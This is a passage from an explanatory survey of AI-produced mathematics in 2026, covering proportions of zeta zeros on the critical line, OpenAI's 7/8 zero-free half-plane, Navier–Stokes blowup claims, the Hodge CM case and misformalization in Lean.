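The last row shows how much the result depends on the method. Pearce-Crump started from a 1974 version of Selberg's method by Zhuravlev, which gives about 2.5 per cent after corrections. Zhuravlev had only an upper bound for a key average, and calculating that average exactly raises the figure to at least 5.7 per cent with the same mollifier. Pearce-Crump also adjusted the mollifier and reached 6.78 per cent, the best anyone has obtained from Selberg's approach. He says this is far below the record. The work is useful for other functions similar to ζ, where the stronger methods may not be available.

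### Montgomery's argument

In 1973 Hugh Montgomery studied a different question, how many of the zeros are simple. A simple zero has multiplicity one. For example, x = 0 is a simple zero of x and a double zero of x². N(T) counts a double zero twice. Assuming the Riemann hypothesis, Montgomery proved that at least two thirds of the zeros are simple.

He considered all pairs of zeros up to a given height, including each zero paired with itself, and gave each pair a weight that is 1 if the two zeros coincide and generally smaller the further apart they are. Using the primes, he showed that the weights add up to about 4/3 times the number of zeros. Knausgård (2026), in *More than 83.9% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, calls this total the energy.

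Suppose there are 600 zeros, so that the energy is 800. If all of them were simple, pairing each with itself would use 600 and leave 200. A double zero counts as two zeros but uses 4, because each of its two copies pairs with both. That is 2 more than two simple zeros use. The remaining 200 therefore allows at most 100 double zeros, which count as 200 of the 600 zeros, so at least 400 must be simple. Zeros of higher multiplicity use even more.

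This calculation ignores pairs of different zeros, which is safe only if their weights are never negative. If all the zeros lie on one line, one can choose weights that meet this condition. If some lie off the line, the weights can be negative and might cancel the contribution of the double zeros. Choosing better weights doesn't help because, as Lamzouri (2026) points out in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*, the argument would need a function whose real part is never negative in the complex plane. Among the functions that could serve here, only constants do this.

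Montgomery's calculation of the energy from the primes did not depend on the hypothesis. Farzad Aryan made this explicit in 2022 for the simplest choice of weights, and Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh extended it in 2024. Goldston and Suriajaya then showed that if all the zeros were within a distance of the line that shrinks faster than 1/log T, two thirds of them would be simple and two thirds would lie on the line. They asked what would follow without this assumption.

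### Claude's proof

Claude (2026), *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, proves that at least two thirds of the zeros are simple and on the critical line, without assuming the Riemann hypothesis. An unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude wrote the paper in August 2026.

The proof replaces Montgomery's sum over pairs with a matrix, a square table of numbers. It uses about as many short wave-like functions as there are zeros between heights T and 2T, spaced evenly over that range. Weil's explicit formula, an identity between sums over zeros and sums over primes, gives a number for every pair of these functions, and these numbers fill the matrix. The matrix is symmetric, so it scales space along perpendicular directions by factors called eigenvalues, some of which may be negative.

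We can calculate two properties of this matrix from the primes. Its trace (the sum of its eigenvalues) is about N, the number of zeros in the range. The sum of the squares of its eigenvalues is about 4N/3, which is the same quantity as Montgomery's energy.

The zeros determine its structure. A zero on the critical line contributes a piece with one positive eigenvalue. A zero off the line has a mirror image on the other side, and together they contribute a piece with one positive and one negative eigenvalue. The pieces overlap, which changes the sizes of the eigenvalues, but by Sylvester's law of inertia, changing coordinates can't change how many are positive. A version of this law shows that the off-line pieces together have at most as many positive eigenvalues as there are off-line pairs.

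An isolated pair off the line shows why this is enough. The pair counts as two zeros, so its eigenvalues sum to 2. One of them is negative, so the other is greater than 2 and its square is greater than 4. The pair therefore uses at least as much energy as a double zero on the line. In the example with 600 zeros, the spare energy of 200 allows at most 100 double zeros and off-line pairs combined, which leaves at least 400 zeros that are both simple and on the line.

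For overlapping pieces, the proof uses a rank–trace inequality. Let P be the part of the matrix that comes from simple zeros on the line and Q the rest. If Q has at most b positive eigenvalues, then

rank P ≥ 2 tr P + 4 tr Q − 4b − ‖P + Q‖²,

where tr is the trace, the rank of P is the number of its nonzero eigenvalues, and ‖P + Q‖² is the energy. Let s be the number of simple zeros on the line. Each gives P at most one eigenvalue and adds at most 1 to its trace, so the rank and the trace of P are both at most s. Every multiple zero or off-line pair accounts for at least two of the other zeros, so b is at most (N − s)/2. Since tr P + tr Q is about N, the inequality gives

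s ≥ 4N − 2s − 2(N − s) − 4N/3 = 2N/3,

apart from errors that become negligible compared with N. The inequality itself comes from elementary facts such as (x − 1)² ≥ 0 and (x − 2)² ≥ 0, applied to the eigenvalues.

The two-thirds figure comes from weighting the wave-like functions evenly. A cosine-shaped weighting, which Montgomery and Taylor had found in the 1970s, lowers the energy from 1.3333N to about 1.3275N and raises the proportion to 0.6725. The argument also works for Dirichlet L-functions, which are closely related to ζ.

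### How the result was checked

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how the proof came about. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis itself. When none of its first 650 ideas worked, he told it to try again. Claude then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, while Sumner gave mostly encouragement and no mathematical guidance. Only two of the copies developed the key ideas, and 13 checked arguments. The copies also looked for counterexamples, proved the result again from scratch and searched 54 papers for an earlier proof.

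Alpöge and Ralph Furman, another mathematician at Anthropic, then derived the argument independently. They take responsibility for it in their own version, *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026), which credits Claude with finding and writing the proof. Eric Easley, also at Anthropic, worked with Claude on a Lean proof that relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

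Brian Conrey and Daniel Goldston, who are from outside the company, examined the paper at short notice. Anthropic thanks them but doesn't quote an opinion from either. They were well placed to find a mistake, since Conrey had held the record for the proportion of zeros on the line and Goldston had helped pose the question that the paper answers.

Lamzouri's paper is stronger public evidence, because he found a different proof within a month. He thought Claude's argument was technically intricate and its main mechanism hard to see. He replaced the matrix with a single inequality about functions and applied the theorem of Baluyot and colleagues directly. His approach also gave new results, including a proof that at least 88.76 per cent of the zeros are simple, on the line, or both. The company Axiom Math produced Lean certificates for his work.

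The checks were less reliable for the paper's account of earlier records. Claude's paper gives 66.03 per cent as the previous best proportion of distinct zeros, where each zero counts once whatever its multiplicity. Lamzouri and Knausgård both cite a theorem by Ki and Lee that gives more than 70 per cent. Claude's figure of 83.6 per cent is higher than both, so the paper's theorem is unaffected, but the improvement was smaller than the paper claimed.

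### The ceiling of the method

Claude's method cannot get much beyond 0.6725. The calculation of the energy uses primes up to about T. Using larger primes would require knowing how often two primes occur a given distance apart, which is the kind of question the twin prime conjecture is about. In the first version of the paper, Claude estimated that proving 70, 80 or 90 per cent by the same method would require primes up to about T^1.04, T^1.26 or T^1.70.

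The paper establishes a precise limit on what the method can prove, the same way Selberg did for sieves. It describes an artificial arrangement of points that matches everything the method can calculate about the zeros, but in which only about 68.2 per cent of the points are simple and on the line. An argument that uses only that information therefore cannot prove a larger proportion. The limit, unlike the theorem about two thirds, depends on a numerical calculation that Lean's kernel did not check.

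Later work has stayed below the ceiling. By October, Knausgård could list more than a dozen claims between 0.67300 and 0.673492, many of them in unrefereed preprints. He obtained his own bound, 0.67353, by including some of the energy from pairs of neighbouring zeros. With his choice of weights, this approach can't exceed 0.67383. He also mentions a report that claims 0.7962 by using higher powers of the matrix, though the report describes its own analysis as unverified. According to Claude's paper, higher powers add nothing unless one assumes unproved statements about primes, so the report would have to explain how it avoids this.

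Even a bound of 100 per cent would allow a vanishing share of zeros off the critical line. Claude's paper gives another reason why the method can't prove the Riemann hypothesis. The method's inputs also hold for certain other functions, such as the Davenport–Heilbronn function, that are known to have zeros off their critical lines. A proof of the hypothesis must therefore use some property of ζ that these functions lack.

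### A contribution or only a record?

Number theorists called the result a real contribution to the study of the zeros but said it had no bearing on the hypothesis. James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had been "in need of a new real idea" and that the proof seemed to provide one. He added that even on an optimistic view "there is no pathway for any of these approaches" to reach the Riemann hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was more interested in what the result showed about AI. Claude had moved from the question it received to one it could answer, which he took as evidence that such systems can do research as well as solve problems people select for them.

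One can also argue that the result is only a record. The magazine itself considered the hypothesis no closer to a solution than a week earlier. The ingredients were also old. Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, derives the same 0.6725 from a paper by Bombieri and another by Murty and Zaharescu. Both papers date from around 2000, and all three men were at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in the spring of that year. Ye concludes that mathematicians could have proved the bound 26 years before Claude did.

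Ye's argument shows that the proof needed no recent theory, but not that it was easy to find. When he wrote in November, he already knew which two papers to combine and what kind of inequality would connect them. Bombieri had observed that off-line pairs produce negative eigenvalues, but according to Claude's paper, no earlier work is known to have combined the number of positive eigenvalues with Montgomery's energy. Goldston and his colleagues had spent several years on almost exactly this problem and still needed an assumption about where the zeros lie.

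The method is better evidence of the result's importance than the size of the improvement is. The method removed an assumption that had been part of Montgomery's argument for 53 years, and others could use it immediately. In September, *Simple critical zeros and distinct zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) applied Lamzouri's version to zeros in short ranges of height.

The November proof of the full hypothesis made the bound for zeros on the line obsolete. It doesn't settle whether all the zeros are simple, because, as Knausgård notes, nobody knows how to derive this from the hypothesis. But Bui and Heath-Brown had already shown that if the hypothesis holds, at least 19/27 of the zeros (about 70.4 per cent) are simple. Their result is now unconditional, and it gives a higher proportion of simple zeros than Claude's bound or Knausgård's.

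## How was the zero-free half-plane of October 2026 assessed?

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released several hundred mathematical results by a model that was not open to the public. One manuscript, dated 30 September, contains a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The nontrivial zeros are symmetric about the critical line, so their real parts would all lie between 1/8 and 7/8. A proof for any boundary below 1 establishes the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and no such proof was known at the end of 2025. A companion manuscript, dated 5 October, gives a different proof for the weaker boundary 11/12.

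The theorem also covers functions related to ζ. A Dirichlet L-function is a sum like the one for ζ, with coefficients that repeat with a fixed period. For example, number theorists use 1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + … to compare the primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 with those that leave remainder 3. Hecke L-functions play the same role in larger number systems. Liu (2026), in *Improved Zero-Free Half-Planes for the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*, restates the full theorem, in which the boundary 7/8 holds for every Dirichlet L-function and for every Hecke L-function of finite order over the number system generated by √−3.

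### What a fixed half-plane adds

The earlier zero-free regions narrow with height. At height 10^1000, those that Ford made explicit reach only about 0.00005 to the left of the line with real part 1, while OpenAI's half-plane reaches 0.125 to the left at every height. For Dirichlet L-functions, the older regions also narrow as the period grows, and they do not exclude one real zero very close to 1, called a Landau–Siegel zero. A fixed zero-free half-plane for the whole family rules out such zeros.

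The difference matters for counting primes. Let ψ(x) be the sum of log p over all powers of primes p up to x. This weighted count is close to x, and Riemann's explicit formula expresses the difference through the nontrivial zeros ρ:

ψ(x) = x − Σ x^ρ/ρ + small terms.

A zero with real part β and height γ contributes a term of size about x^β/|γ|. If no β exceeds 7/8, the total error is at most about x^(7/8) (log x)², for the following reasons:

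1. Cutting the sum off at height T costs an error of about x (log x)²/T.
2. Each remaining term is at most x^(7/8)/|γ|. The values of 1/|γ| up to height T add up to a constant times (log T)².
3. With T = x^(1/8), both errors are at most about x^(7/8) (log x)².

A narrowing region can't give a fixed exponent in step 2, because zeros higher up might have real parts ever closer to 1. With the older regions, the error is smaller than x by a factor that grows more slowly than any power of x.

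Visser (2026), in *Primes between 8th powers?*, quotes a version with explicit constants that Fiori and Jaskari derived from the 7/8 theorem. For x = 10^100, it guarantees that ψ(x) agrees with x to about 14 digits, compared with about 46 under the full Riemann hypothesis. Visser uses the explicit version to show that there is a prime between n^8 and (n + 1)^8 for every positive whole number n. For large n, this works because the gap between these powers is more than 8n^7, while the error in approximating ψ(x) by x is only about 0.03n^7 at each end. Without the half-plane, the best comparable result for every n was for roughly 86th powers.

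In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University calls the implications "staggering" and says that "the vast majority of consequences of RH already follow from quasi-RH". This is right for the many applications that need only some fixed power of x, but less true where the size of the exponent matters. For example, the half-plane guarantees a prime in an interval of length x^(7/8), which improves on Baker, Harman and Pintz's x^0.525 only for the smaller x that their theorem doesn't cover.

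### How the proof works

The aim is to show that a long sum of plus and minus signs nearly cancels. The Möbius function μ(n) is 0 if some square larger than 1 divides n. Otherwise it is 1 when n has an even number of prime factors and −1 when it has an odd number. When the real part of s is above 1,

1/ζ(s) = Σ μ(n)/n^s.

Wherever ζ is zero, 1/ζ becomes infinite. If the sum of μ(n) up to x never gets much larger than x^(7/8), the series for 1/ζ converges for all real parts above 7/8, so ζ has no zeros there. The signs of μ(n) are the same parity information that sieves can't detect, so the proof gets it from Gauss sums instead.

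A Gauss sum adds up points on a circle, one for each remainder after division by a fixed number. Clavin (2022), in *Caltech Mathematicians Solve 19th Century Number Riddle*, compares the remainders to hours on a clock face. In a cubic Gauss sum, each point also carries a factor that depends on how its remainder relates to the cubes among the remainders. The length of the sum is easy to calculate, but its direction is not. In the 19th century Ernst Kummer calculated a normalised version by hand for 45 primes and found that the values clustered toward the positive end of their range. Patterson later conjectured a precise form of this bias, which Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn proved in 2021 assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Xu and Sang's *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) cites Dunn and Radziwiłł's summation formulas for cubic Gauss sums as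 background to OpenAI's proof.

OpenAI's model worked with the Eisenstein integers, the numbers a + bω where a and b are whole and ω is a complex cube root of 1. The zeta function of this system is ζ multiplied by a Dirichlet L-function, so a half-plane without zeros for the product is also one for ζ. Liu's summary and a shorter one in *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the techniques in OpenAI's release, describe an argument of roughly this form:

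1. Take the Möbius sum over Eisenstein integers c. Multiply each term by a sixth root of 1 that depends on how another Eisenstein integer u relates to sixth powers modulo c, and add up the results for many different u.
2. Apply Poisson summation, which replaces the sum over u with a sum over frequencies. The sixth roots of 1 become Gauss sums. Multiplying one of these by μ(c) gives a cubic Gauss sum, up to a simple factor, so the unpredictable sign no longer appears separately.
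3. Cubic Gauss sums are coefficients of the cubic theta function, which Patterson constructed in 1977. The symmetries of this function limit how large the whole average can be.
4. Return to the original average and sort it by u. If u is a sixth power, the extra factors are all 1, leaving the plain Möbius sum. Any other u gives the Möbius sum for a different L-function, which can be large only if that function has a zero far to the right. Estimates across the whole family show that too few functions have such zeros to affect the result.
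5. The whole average is small and so are the contributions from the other u. The plain Möbius sum must therefore be small too.

Step 4 uses information about the zeros of the same family of functions. This is not circular, because the proof is by contradiction. It assumes that the family's zeros extend to some real part β above 7/8 and then shows that they all stop short of β.

Liu also explains where the two boundaries come from. The first stage of the argument gives 11/12. The second stage builds extra prime factors into the average. If the average has scale Z and the extra factors have total size Z^ℓ, comparing the two estimates gives the boundary

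11/12 − ℓ/4.

One unwanted error term disappears as long as ℓ is at most 1/6, and taking ℓ = 1/6 gives 7/8.

Dunn told Quanta that the proof was "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". *What the Machine Invented* similarly rates the overall design as a combination that leans toward being new. The use of known ideas was surprising because mathematicians had expected such a result to need new concepts.

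### The first reactions and checks

Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that Alex Kontorovich, chair of the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said a human who had proved the theorem would have earned "an instant Fields Medal", one of the highest awards in mathematics. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University told Quanta that it was AI's most significant achievement in mathematics so far, "by quite a margin". Both were judging the theorem's importance, so their praise is not evidence that the proof is correct.

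The first such evidence was a Lean proof of the 7/8 theorem, described in OpenAI's repository by 7 October. Liu notes that it covers the statements for ζ, Dirichlet L-functions and the Hecke L-functions, but not the applications later in the manuscript. On 7 October, Hakimoglu-Brown wrote that no independent mathematicians had confirmed the manuscript, and that he had examined neither its proof nor the formalization.

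Visser was still cautious a week later. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three of the release's 722 preprints and corrected another 12. He warned that automatic translation into Lean can change a statement's meaning. That risk is fairly small here, because Mathlib already contains the zeta function and the statement that ζ(s) is never 0 when the real part of s exceeds 7/8 is short enough for a specialist to check by eye.

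By 19 October, when Quanta published its report, human experts had worked through the argument. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) summarises a Georgia Tech account dated 22 October, in which Dunn believed that the 11/12 manuscript was correct, though he and other mathematicians were still reviewing its argument and sources. People at OpenAI had edited that manuscript to make it more readable. Dunn was well placed to find a mistake because the proof builds on his techniques. But he endorsed the 11/12 result, so in October the evidence for 7/8 still came mainly from Lean.

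### Better constants and wider families

A few days after the release, Liu first lowered the boundary from 0.875 to 0.874975 by raising ℓ by 1/10,000. Adjusting the other parameters lowered it further, to about 0.874957, and Liu proved that this is the best value this system of estimates can give. Xu and Sang then got past that limit by replacing one of the estimates with an average over many functions, which gave 0.8748867. Newton tuned the parameters of their version and lowered the boundary by about another 0.00000005, to a value that still rounds to 0.875 to three decimal places.

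These papers are weak evidence for OpenAI's proof because they use its intermediate results, so a mistake in one of those could affect them all. Changing a parameter requires checking every inequality that contains it, which might expose a mistake. But Liu used OpenAI's Codex to draft the paper, check references and search for better bounds, and Anthropic's Claude to audit it, so it's hard to tell how much of this checking a person did. Liu's Lean proof is stronger evidence. If it adds no assumptions, it fully proves a slightly stronger theorem, although by the same method.

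Cureton and Thorner extended the result to every number field, which is a number system formed by adding roots of polynomials to the fractions. Each number field has its own version of ζ, called its Dedekind zeta function, and they proved that none of these functions has a zero with real part above 31/32. *Averages of Artin characters and their relation to the Davenport–Heilbronn theorem* (2026) reports that they built on OpenAI's methods and used AxiomProver, an AI system, to generate and verify the proof. The fractions are a number field and ζ is their Dedekind zeta function, so the computer-checked proof is separate evidence that the method gives some fixed half-plane, but it doesn't confirm the boundary 7/8. Liu (2026) then lowered the boundary for all number fields to about 0.8748866 in *Zero-Free Half-Planes for Hecke L-Functions over Number Fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*. A Lean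 proof of that result is still in progress.

### A second route through the Gaussian integers

Ji (2026), *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)*, gives the most independent argument. Ji replaced the Eisenstein integers with the Gaussian integers, and cubic Gauss sums with quartic ones, which depend on fourth powers. When a quartic Gauss sum is scaled to length 1, its square equals the Möbius function μ up to a simple factor, so the Möbius signs can again be absorbed into the Gauss sums.

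In Ji's proof, the whole average has size at most about X^1.115, where X sets the length of the sums. The average contains the plain Möbius sum multiplied by about X^0.116, and dividing by this factor leaves about X^0.998. The contributions from other values of u are slightly larger and determine the final boundary, 599/600.

Ji took the idea from OpenAI's proof, but his own proof doesn't assume OpenAI's theorem. For the most difficult estimates, he uses a zero-density bound by de Faveri and work on quartic Gauss sums by David, Dunn, Hamieh and Lin. A mistake specific to OpenAI's calculations with cubic theta functions would therefore not affect his proof. If Ji's preprint is correct, it is good evidence that the quasi-Riemann hypothesis could be proved with these methods. It doesn't support OpenAI's exact boundary of 7/8, because Ji's boundary of 599/600 is much weaker.

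### Papers that assume the result

Several other follow-ups, by Hakimoglu-Brown, Visser, and Fiori and Jaskari, work out consequences of the 7/8 boundary. They assume the theorem, so they provide no evidence that it is correct. Deriving something known to be false would have cast doubt on the theorem, but deriving plausible results doesn't confirm it.

*Irreducibility Testing of Sparse Polynomials over Integers is NP-hard* (2026) handles this dependence well. It uses Cureton and Thorner's theorem to estimate how prime ideals, the counterparts of primes in a number field, are distributed. It states that the main reduction would be conditional without the theorem, so a reader can see what would be lost if the theorem were wrong. The number of papers that cite the theorem in this way is not evidence that it is correct.

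| Who | Boundary | Functions covered | Evidence for OpenAI's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | 0.874957 | Same families as OpenAI | Reuses OpenAI's argument, but has its own Lean proof |
| Xu and Sang | 0.8748867 | Same families as OpenAI | Little, because it starts from OpenAI's boundary |
| Cureton and Thorner | 31/32 | All number fields | Separate computer-checked proof by related methods |
| Ji | 599/600 | ζ and the zeta function of the Gaussian integers | Different number system and inputs |
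| Visser | 7/8 | ζ | None, because it assumes the boundary |

### Did the partial results lead to the November proof?

Alpöge's proof of 20 November showed that the October theorem was true for ζ and for Dirichlet L-functions. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the checked theorems cover the generalized Riemann hypothesis for all Dirichlet L-functions, but not for every wider family. Alpöge's proof doesn't show that OpenAI's argument was correct, since a flawed argument can still reach a true conclusion.

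There are some reasons to suspect that the October result helped with the November proof. Geekweek's *Wyścig o milion dolarów z AI. Matematycy wątpią w sens dalszej pracy* (2026) describes the proof as a development of that result but names no source. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Alpöge said he began serious work on 6 October, the day of OpenAI's release. Both proofs also use theta functions in some form, and IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) lists theta lifts among the steps in Alpöge's timeline.

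Alpöge describes a different origin. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge praised OpenAI's "good taste" in mathematics, but his example was its work on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

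The code doesn't import OpenAI's formal proof either. Mint reports that its only direct dependency is Mathlib, so it would have to re-prove anything it used from the October proof. Theta functions are only a weak link between the two works. Theta lifts are a standard way to carry functions from one symmetry group to another, whereas OpenAI's proof uses one particular theta function for its coefficients.

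The available evidence therefore doesn't show that the October theorem was a step toward the November proof, but it doesn't rule out some influence. Alpöge admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his description of them might make no sense. A fuller exposition than Rubinstein's draft guide could reveal a connection.

The case for the August result on the critical line is weaker still. Alpöge knew that argument well from checking it, but none of these reports of his November statement connects the two. Anthropic said in August that it didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis, and so far they haven't led to one.

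Predictions about when the hypothesis would be proved were much less accurate. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that Tao suggested in October that humans and AI might prove it by 2050. In the Georgia Tech account, Dunn had said it was too early to tell whether the new work would help with the full hypothesis. The proof appeared four weeks later. Experts could judge what the August method could not prove, but that didn't let them predict when someone would find a different method.

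### What keeps its value

The full theorem made most of the new boundaries obsolete. This includes Ji's, because the zeta function of the Gaussian integers is ζ times a Dirichlet L-function. Visser's theorem on eighth powers no longer depends on an unproved half-plane, but the full hypothesis gives a stronger result. The same kind of calculation shows that there is a prime between any two consecutive cubes.

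The October argument may still be the better explanation of why there are no zeros near the line with real part 1. Experts understood its main steps within two weeks, whereas Alpöge's machine-written draft is more than 250,000 pages long and he has yet to write a readable version. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* predicts that mathematicians will spend months searching his proof for insights.

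The October theorem also covers some functions that the November proof does not. One example is the zeta function of the number field formed by adding the cube root of 2 to the rational numbers. It equals ζ multiplied by a Hecke L-function over the field generated by √−3, and this second factor isn't a product of Dirichlet L-functions. The November proof places the nontrivial zeros of ζ on the critical line but doesn't cover the Hecke L-function, whose known zero-free half-plane comes from OpenAI's theorem and its refinements.

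## Does the theorem match the conjecture it is named after?

A correct theorem can prove less than its announcement suggests, usually because the theorem includes a condition that the headline omits. Finding that condition requires comparing the exact statements of the theorem and the conjecture. For the Navier–Stokes problem, the difference is one term in an equation.

### The four statements in the official problem

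The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. Let u be its velocity at each point and time, and p its pressure. For a fluid that keeps its volume,

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with div u = 0.

The left-hand side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. On the right, νΔu is the friction within the fluid (ν is the viscosity), −∇p is the push from differences in pressure, and f is any outside force, such as gravity. The condition div u = 0 keeps the volume of each piece of fluid constant.

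The Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, made the Navier–Stokes problem one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. The official description, *Existence and smoothness of the Navier–Stokes equation* (Fefferman, 2022), requires a proof of any one of four statements. A function is "smooth" if it can be differentiated any number of times.

| Statement | Space | Outside force | Claim |
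|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of three-dimensional space | None | Every smooth starting velocity gives a flow that stays smooth forever |
| B | A pattern that repeats in every direction | None | The same as A |
| C | All of three-dimensional space | Smooth | For some smooth starting velocity and some smooth force, no smooth flow lasts forever |
| D | A pattern that repeats in every direction | Smooth | The same as C |

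In A and C, the starting velocity must decay quickly at large distances, and the energy of the flow must stay bounded. The force in C must also decay quickly in both space and time.

A and C could both be true. A is false if some smooth flow breaks down with no outside force. That would also prove C, because zero counts as a smooth force. But C could instead be proved using a nonzero force, which would answer the official problem without showing whether a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth. Fefferman says he offered four options to give solvers "reasonable leeway", and Scientific American calls forcing the "often-ignored piece of the Clay problem".

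### What an outside force changes

If f could be anything, C would be easy. One could pick a velocity that becomes infinite (a blowup) and choose f to make the two sides of the equation equal. But f would then usually become infinite too.

The same thing happens with a single number v that changes at the rate f − v. For v to equal 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1, f has to be 1/(1 − t)² + 1/(1 − t), which also becomes infinite. If v changes at the rate f + v² instead, the same v needs no force, because the v² term alone produces its growth. The Navier–Stokes equations also have a term that is quadratic in the velocity, (u · ∇)u, but friction and pressure can counteract it. The difficulty in C is to find a flow whose speed becomes infinite while the force stays smooth.

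OpenAI announced such a flow on 8 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a system of AI agents proved statements C and D and produced a Lean proof. The fluid starts at rest, and its energy stays finite throughout. A vortex spirals inward and becomes longer and thinner as it speeds up. The acceleration, pressure and friction terms all become very large, but they cancel so precisely that only a smooth force is left.

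The example depends on the force, because without it a fluid that starts at rest stays at rest. OpenAI's theorem therefore leaves A and B open.

### Four blowup results

The Euler equations are the Navier–Stokes equations with ν = 0, so they describe a fluid without friction. The prize does not cover them, although Fefferman calls the corresponding questions about them very important. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a proof of blowup for the three-dimensional Euler equations with a smooth outside force.

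Tao (2026) explains that the proof extends an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The approach builds a solution in stages by adding small, localised waves of increasing frequency. The existing flow amplifies each new wave exponentially until the wave dominates, and the wave barely affects the slower parts of the flow. Earlier uses of this approach on similar equations needed a rougher force, so the advance was making the force smooth.

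OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for the Euler equation* claims a different result about the Euler equations, blowup with no outside force. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed the same for Navier–Stokes.

| | With a smooth outside force | With no outside force |
|---|---|---|
| Euler (no friction) | Buckmaster and Alpöge, September | OpenAI, September |
| Navier–Stokes (friction) | OpenAI, September | Buckmaster and Alpöge, November |

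In each row, blowup without a force is the stronger result, since a force of zero is always allowed. Blowup in the first row doesn't imply blowup in the second, because friction might prevent a blowup that happens without it.

News reports can easily leave out these distinctions. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, writes that Buckmaster and Alpöge "had blown up the Euler equations", without adding that an outside force acted on their fluid. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) opens with a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations and doesn't mention the force there either. Its headline is defensible, since C and D are part of the official problem, but a reader could come away believing that a fluid can blow up without an outside force, which OpenAI didn't claim to have proved.

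### Where the assessment stands

Three days after the announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said that the problem "has apparently been settled". The institute has not gone further since, and on 4 December its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) still referred to "claims" and described its evaluation as unhurried. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which relays a BBC report, says that people have not yet verified OpenAI's solution as confidently as the Riemann proof. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

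If OpenAI's proof is correct, it answers the problem as Fefferman wrote it. His description lists statements C and D, and the Clay Mathematics Institute (2022) accepts a resolution in either direction under its prize rules.

The November claim is less settled. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper on 20 November without a file of numerical data that a key step needs. At that point nobody outside the team had checked the claim, and nobody could fully do so without the file. Understanding AI is right that the stated result is stronger than OpenAI's, but the evidence for it is weaker for now.

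### The Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties

The Hodge conjecture is another Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute states it for every "projective algebraic manifold", which is a smooth shape, possibly of high dimension, defined by polynomial equations in projective space. Topologists describe the holes in such a shape with objects called cohomology classes. The conjecture is that all classes of a certain type come from smaller shapes inside the manifold that are also defined by polynomials.

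OpenAI's October release included a manuscript on the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties. "Abelian" and "CM" each narrow the claim. Abelian varieties are the manifolds covered by the conjecture whose points can be added together, somewhat like numbers. The one-dimensional ones are elliptic curves. CM, short for complex multiplication, means that the variety has unusually many maps to itself that respect this addition.

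The elliptic curve y² = x³ − x has complex multiplication (CM). Replacing x by −x and y by iy gives −y² = −x³ + x, which is the same equation with the signs reversed, so the substitution maps the curve to itself. Most elliptic curves have no extra map of this kind. Elliptic curves form a continuous family with one complex parameter. One could number the CM curves in it 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is impossible for the whole family. The Hodge conjecture is easy for curves, so this example only illustrates how special the CM condition is. CM abelian varieties are also rare among abelian varieties in higher dimensions, and abelian varieties are themselves rare among projective manifolds.

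But this case has value, unlike the case of powers of 2 for the Collatz conjecture. James Milne proved in 1999 that the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties would imply another famous conjecture, due to John Tate, for abelian varieties over finite number systems. A correct proof of the CM case would therefore be important, but it would leave the Hodge conjecture open for most manifolds. The description "a proof of the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties" is accurate only with its last four words.

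### When the formal statement is wrong

A computer-checked proof can still prove the wrong statement. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that the proof checker Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. Somebody still has to confirm that this statement matches the conjecture. A formal statement that expresses something other than what its author meant is called a misformalization.

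A theorem can fail to match its conjecture because the formal statement leaves out a condition. Suppose someone writes the Riemann hypothesis as "if ζ(s) = 0, then s has real part 1/2" and forgets to exclude the trivial zeros. That statement is false because ζ(−2) = 0, so a very short Lean proof would appear to refute the Riemann hypothesis. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's proof matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.

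Other mistakes come from conventions in the formal language. The Erdős–Straus conjecture is that for every whole number n from 2 upward, there are positive whole numbers x, y and z with

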